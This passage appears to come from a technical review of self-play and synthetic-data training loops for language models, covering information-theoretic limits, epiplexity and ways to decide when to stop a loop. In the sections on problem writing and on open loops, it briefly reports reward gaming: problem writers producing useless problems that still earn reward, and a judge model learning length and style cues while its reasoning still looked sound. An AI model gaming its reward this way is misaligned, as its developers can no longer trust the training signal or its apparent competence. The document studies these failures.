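where $C$ is the amount of computation and $E$ is the level at which the loss would eventually settle. For web text, $b$ was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to $E$. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. This doesn't mean that self-play predicts text as well as ordinary training, because $E$ can be much higher. Programs can teach general patterns such as copying and nesting, but Cowsik and colleagues point out that facts about a particular world have to come from that world.

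They therefore don't see the method as a replacement for natural data, but it might be useful as a first stage of training. A model that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of natural audio to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that began with random parameters. However, the difference in loss had narrowed considerably by then, and the comparison leaves out the compute used for self-play.

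Cowsik and colleagues used losses on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the method wasn't strictly "zero data", although the networks never trained on that data. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers say it is an open question whether the results hold for larger ones. They also haven't tested whether the mathematical sequences contributed to the predictions.

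### How problem writing fails

Checking the answers exactly can't prevent every failure in these loops, because the writer's reward acts as a second classifier that scores the problems. If the reward gives high scores to some useless problems, the writer can learn to produce them, even though their answers are correct. A program that outputs random bytes is an extreme example.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, describe a similar failure in formal proof, where Lean checks every answer. They attribute the plateaus in long runs to problem writers that learn to produce artificially complex problems, which earn a reward but don't help the solver. To fix this, they give the model a third role, scoring each new problem by how natural it is and how relevant it is to target problems the solver hasn't yet solved. In fewer than 80 rounds, the loop with this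 addition passed the level at which their best ordinary reinforcement learning run was expected to settle. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

Repetition and trivial problems have simpler remedies. All three difficulty rewards are zero or close to it for problems that the solver always gets right. In R-Zero, removing the repetition penalty lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8. Removing the agreement filter instead lowered it to 47.4, and the general reasoning score fell from 31.2 to 26.7, almost back to its starting level.

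Other researchers have tried to filter out faulty questions more directly. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps the majority vote but also compares the two most common answers, since a close vote makes the label doubtful. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. This might expose a mistake that only one version makes consistently, but ambiguous questions also produce disagreement.

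*RISE* (2026), which applies this kind of loop to questions about images, uses a supervisor model to reject invalid questions and unreliable labels. The supervisor caught most of the bad examples, but about three in ten of those it rejected were fine. Losing good examples matters little when the generator can easily produce more. The supervisor's judgement showed no clear decline during training, although this was measured using another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, to identify the bad examples.

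Developers also need a test separate from the solver's reward to tell when such a loop has stopped working. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, the reward drops sharply each time the writer supplies a new, harder set of questions. A falling reward can therefore be a sign of progress, and a rising one may only mean that the questions have become easier or that the solver repeats its own mistakes more consistently.

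## Does the loop create new information?

Some of the loops in the last section ran without human-written problems, answers or documents. An argument based on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, seems to show that such a loop can't give a model any information it didn't already contain.

### The data processing inequality

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average amount by which seeing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, measured in bits. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. A witness who reports it correctly 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits. If a second person hears only the witness and passes the report on, again with 90% accuracy, the second report matches the coin 82% of the time and provides 0.32 bits. The second person can't get more than 0.53 bits about the coin from the first report, no matter how they analyze it.

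In general, if a process computes $Z$ from $Y$ alone, perhaps with random numbers unrelated to $X$, then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

The proof splits the information that $Y$ and $Z$ jointly provide about $X$ in two ways:

$$I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

The second term on the left is zero because $Z$ adds no information about $X$ once $Y$ is known. The last term on the right can't be negative, so $I(X;Z)$ can't exceed $I(X;Y)$. If the second person had also glimpsed the coin, that condition would fail and the 0.53-bit limit would no longer apply.

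Let $X$ be the truth about the task, such as which answers are correct, and let $M_t$ be the model in round $t$. In a closed loop, the next model trains only on data from $M_t$, so $I(X;M_{t+1})\le I(X;M_t)$, which means the model's information about the task can't increase.

Now suppose the loop has a classifier trained on a fixed human dataset $D_C$, while the generator started from a dataset $D_G$. Everything the loop produces comes from these two datasets and random numbers, so in every round

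$$I(X;M_t)\le I(X;D_G,D_C)$$

The generator can therefore gain information from the classifier, as in Yi and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. But the loop cannot gain more information than the two datasets jointly contain, no matter how many rounds it runs.

This ceiling is real, but it can be higher than the level of any one person who supplied the data. When eleven annotators are each right 70% of the time, one label provides 0.12 bits about the correct answer, while their majority vote provides 0.60. The inequality limits information, not accuracy. A model that answers every yes-or-no question wrong has as much mutual information with the truth as one that answers every question right, because reversing its answers gives the truth. A loop can therefore become much more accurate without gaining information, as in sharpening. Nobody knows how to calculate the ceiling for a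 large language model, so the inequality can't show that an existing loop is near it.

### Open and closed loops

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that training on generated data helps only when a signal enters from outside. The signal $S$ might come from a program that checks answers, an environment the model acts in, or a fixed list of requirements (a rubric). With $D$ as the original data, the limit becomes

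$$I(X;M)\le I(X;D)+I(X;S\mid D)$$

They call a loop open if the last term is above zero, which means the signal gives the model information about the task that the data don't.

Most of their evidence comes from earlier results, in which loops without an outside signal collapsed, while loops with proof checkers, program tests or fixed judges improved. They add a case from their own work, in which a judge model had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and decide whether a response complied. They trained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. The responses it judged stayed the same, but it accepted fewer each round, until it rejected almost everything.

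The inequality only rules out a gain in information. It doesn't predict this decline, although Li and colleagues say it does. It would have been equally consistent with a judge that stayed the same or came to accept everything. Qi and colleagues' Gemma model got much better at logic puzzles by training on its own grades, so Li and colleagues' claim that closed loops can't help is also too strong if "help" means higher accuracy.

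A judge can also learn the wrong thing from an outside signal. Li and colleagues trained another judge on data in which all the correct solutions came from one family of models and all the incorrect ones came from another, whose answers were shorter. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising after its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving, and its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics. Mixing the sources fixed the problem. Their criterion can't distinguish a useful signal from a misleading one in advance, and they leave open how a classifier's errors build up over repeated rounds.

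### When the same model applies the rubric

Li and colleagues count a fixed rubric applied by a language model judge as an outside signal, provided the judge doesn't change along with the generator. The judge doesn't have to be very reliable. They had a judge check 1,000 responses against their rubrics 16 times each, and it gave identical verdicts on every item all 16 times for only 24% of the responses. They report that a model trained on these verdicts still did well on new kinds of task, which they attribute to random errors cancelling out.

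A judge from a different company brings in whatever its own training data contained. If the judge is a frozen copy of the generator's starting version $M_0$, then the only other input is the text of the rubric, $R$, and the limit for every later round is

$$I(X;M_t)\le I(X;M_0)+I(X;R\mid M_0)$$

So the rubric can bring in information from outside the loop, even though the verdicts come from inside it. "Keep replies under 200 words" gives the model information about its developers' wishes that it couldn't have worked out, but "Accept only correct proofs" gives it almost no information about which proofs are correct. Freezing the judge can preserve knowledge that the generator might lose during training, but it can't add new knowledge.

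Stability isn't essential either. The Gemma model's grading improved after it trained on its own grades, although its judge changed together with its generator.

Taken literally, the criterion would exclude even Lean, because Lean's verdict on a proof follows from its rules. If $D$ already contains those rules, the verdict adds no information in this sense, and $I(X;S\mid D)$ is zero. The same is true of the result of a Go game, yet AlphaGo Zero had the rules from the start and still improved over millions of games.

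### What computation adds

Under the inequality, a conclusion counts as known as soon as the data imply it, however long it would take to work out. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* argues that the inequality therefore "means much less than meets the eye". In one of its examples, a language model trained on Stockfish's chess games can learn to play well without searching, because the games record the results of Stockfish's search, even though they contain nothing that the rules of chess don't already imply. By contrast, a person who picks one output from 1,024 adds up to 10 bits of information, and a user's private documents may contain facts that no amount of computation could recover.

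Like the chess games, a mathematical proof can give people new information even though the theorem follows from the axioms. A mathematician may not know whether the theorem is true until someone proves it. A reader who had already drawn every possible conclusion from the axioms would gain zero bits from the proof.

One-way functions are the extreme case. They are quick to compute, but no efficient method has more than a negligible chance of recovering a suitable input from the output. Multiplying two large primes, as in Yudkowsky's example, is thought to be one. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them.

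To an unlimited reader, the primes followed by their product contain exactly as much information as the product followed by its primes. For a limited reader, the order matters. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove this for a one-way function $f$ that pairs every $n$-bit input with a different $n$-bit output. If $X$ is a random input and $Y=f(X)$, then

$$H_{\text{poly}}(Y)+H_{\text{poly}}(X\mid Y) > H_{\text{poly}}(X)+H_{\text{poly}}(Y\mid X)+\omega(\log n)$$

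Here $H_{\text{poly}}$ is the uncertainty that remains for a reader whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, and $\omega(\log n)$ is a term that grows faster than the logarithm of $n$. With ordinary entropy, the two sides would be equal without the $\omega(\log n)$ term.

A problem writer can set a hard problem whose answer it already knows. For example, it can multiply two primes and ask the solver to find them from the product. But the solver may learn nothing if it can't discover a method for doing so. A loop needs problems whose solutions have a pattern the solver can learn.

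### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of such patterns, which they call epiplexity. A computer can describe data in two parts: a program that captures their regularities, and the remaining details that the program can't predict. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, let $P^*$ be the one with the shortest total description:

$$P^*=\arg\min_P\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

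The length of this program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data. The expected length of the second part is the data's time-bounded entropy, a measure of what still looks random. A long string of random bits has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to 0 and 1 at every position. The pattern 010101… is low in both.

In their clearest example, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells, each containing 0 or 1, would look like after 48 steps. The row starts out random, and at each step a fixed rule sets every cell's new value based only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The table compares three of these rules, labelled by their standard numbers.

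| Rule | A cell's next value | What still looks random | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Little | Low |
| 30 | The opposite of its left neighbour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1, otherwise the same as its left neighbour | Nearly everything | Almost none |
| 54 | Reversed if at least one neighbour is 1, otherwise unchanged | Some of it | High |

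All three rules are equally short, take the same amount of calculation to run, and completely determine the final row, but the models learned different amounts from them. Rule 15 moves the whole row two cells to the right every two steps, so 48 steps move it 48 cells, and the models learned this simple shift quickly. They made no progress on Rule 30, whose output looks random. On Rule 54, they kept improving with more computation, probably by learning how recurring patterns move and collide.

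Researchers can estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data and adding up how much its loss at each step exceeded its final loss. The total is small if the model learns everything at once or learns nothing.

More epiplexity isn't always better. Once models had enough computation to simulate Rule 54 step by step, they could use the short rule itself, and measured epiplexity fell abruptly. The measure doesn't depend on whether the patterns are useful, either. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the models trained that way were better at judging who was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

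None of this contradicts the data processing inequality. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) accept the inequality as an upper limit and argue that different methods give a limited learner access to different parts of the information within that limit.

### Measuring what a loop has left to learn

In the ICML position paper *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use epiplexity to explain why self-play stalls. They argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contain more for the model to learn than the previous round's.

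In experiments with Absolute Zero's deduction, abduction and induction tasks, tasks from stronger problem writers had higher epiplexity, and induction tasks had the most. Epiplexity rose and then fell as the solver's size increased. The proposed explanation for the fall is that larger models memorise the tasks.

They then ran Absolute Zero's training loop for nine rounds with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The solver's reward rose on all three kinds of task, and on abduction it went from 0.15 to 0.94. The table shows the epiplexity of the tasks in thousands of bits.

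| Round | Induction | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 48.8 | 146.2 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 49.4 | 156.3 |
| 3 | 458.9 | 49.2 | 148.9 |
| 4 | 459.6 | 162.5 | 157.4 |
| 5 | 76.5 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| 6 | 76.7 | 177.6 | 45.2 |
| 7 | 462.1 | 181.3 | 151.7 |
| 8 | 77.2 | 183.3 | 151.8 |
| 9 | 474.3 | 49.2 | 160.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the loop did not steadily increase learnable information, which they measured as epiplexity. But the values in each column jump between two levels with almost nothing in between, which looks more like a measurement fault than a sixfold change in the tasks. They calculated epiplexity at whichever pass through the data gave the shortest total description, so a tiny difference in description length between two passes could have caused a large jump. They also say that the solver got worse, but give no test scores to show it.

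They propose three conditions for sustained improvement:

- **Asymmetric co-evolution:** Writing and checking problems should be easier than solving them, and the problem writer and classifier should be updated as the solver improves.
- **Growing capacity:** The model should get more parameters or more computation per problem as the data become richer.
- **Active information seeking:** The system should look for outside material suited to what it can currently learn.

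Their experiments didn't test a loop that meets these conditions. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human with a network of fixed size and no outside material, so a growing network and outside material can't always be necessary. Only outside material can raise the limit set by the data processing inequality. The other two conditions help a system use information it already has.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, tried a simpler measure on R-Zero, the loop whose labels come from majority votes. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. If the small model fits the earlier round perfectly, the difference is

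$$C_t=D_{\text{KL}}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1})+H(P_t)-H(P_{t-1})$$

where $P_t$ is the distribution of the data in round $t$. The first term measures how far the data have changed, and the other two measure the change in their variety.

In a 15-round run, $C_t$ reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline clearly in round 9. Wang and colleagues suggest stopping a loop when $C_t$ stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds, which would have worked well here. But $C_t$ measures novelty, not value. It would be high if the writer suddenly produced random text, and it could be zero for questions that are new but less varied.

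### Computing consequences and observing facts

The inequality and the reply to it apply to different kinds of knowledge. A closed loop can work out consequences of the information it already has. If its data are compatible with several possible facts, it needs an observation to determine which is true. Zenil and colleagues similarly distinguish formal subjects, where axioms and proof checkers can correct errors, from science, which needs observation and experiment.

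The factors of 8,051, the product in Yudkowsky's example, belong to the first kind. A loop could guess pairs of numbers, multiply them and keep any pair that gives 8,051. Nobody has to supply the answer, because multiplying a pair shows whether it is correct. The same check works for a 600-digit product of two primes, but the loop would probably never find a pair to keep. For this kind of knowledge, the practical limits are computation and the available methods.

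A medical question can belong to the second kind. Suppose one of two new drugs works better, but all existing data fit either possibility equally well. A model might then choose each drug half the time. If developers train it on its own majority vote, it will end up choosing the same drug every time, still with only a 50% chance of being right. More computation can't improve those odds, but a trial that identifies the better drug 90% of the time would provide 0.53 bits, as much as the witness to the coin toss.

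Some physical facts, like mathematical results, can be worked out from what is already known. For example, past observations and the laws of motion are enough to calculate the date of the next solar eclipse. Older trials might likewise settle the drug question if somebody combined them correctly. In such cases, a loop could make no new observations and still discover something that no human knew.

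New observations don't have to be human data. Zenil and colleagues point out that a system could run its own experiments with little human involvement. Such a system would be autonomous, but its loop would be open because the experiments would bring in information from outside.

The share of outside data can even shrink towards zero, if it shrinks slowly enough. In Zenil and colleagues' simplified model, each new generator learns the exact mixture of its predecessor's outputs and data from the true distribution. If the share of true data is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds. If the share starts at 1/2 but halves every round, the error never falls below about 29% of its original size.
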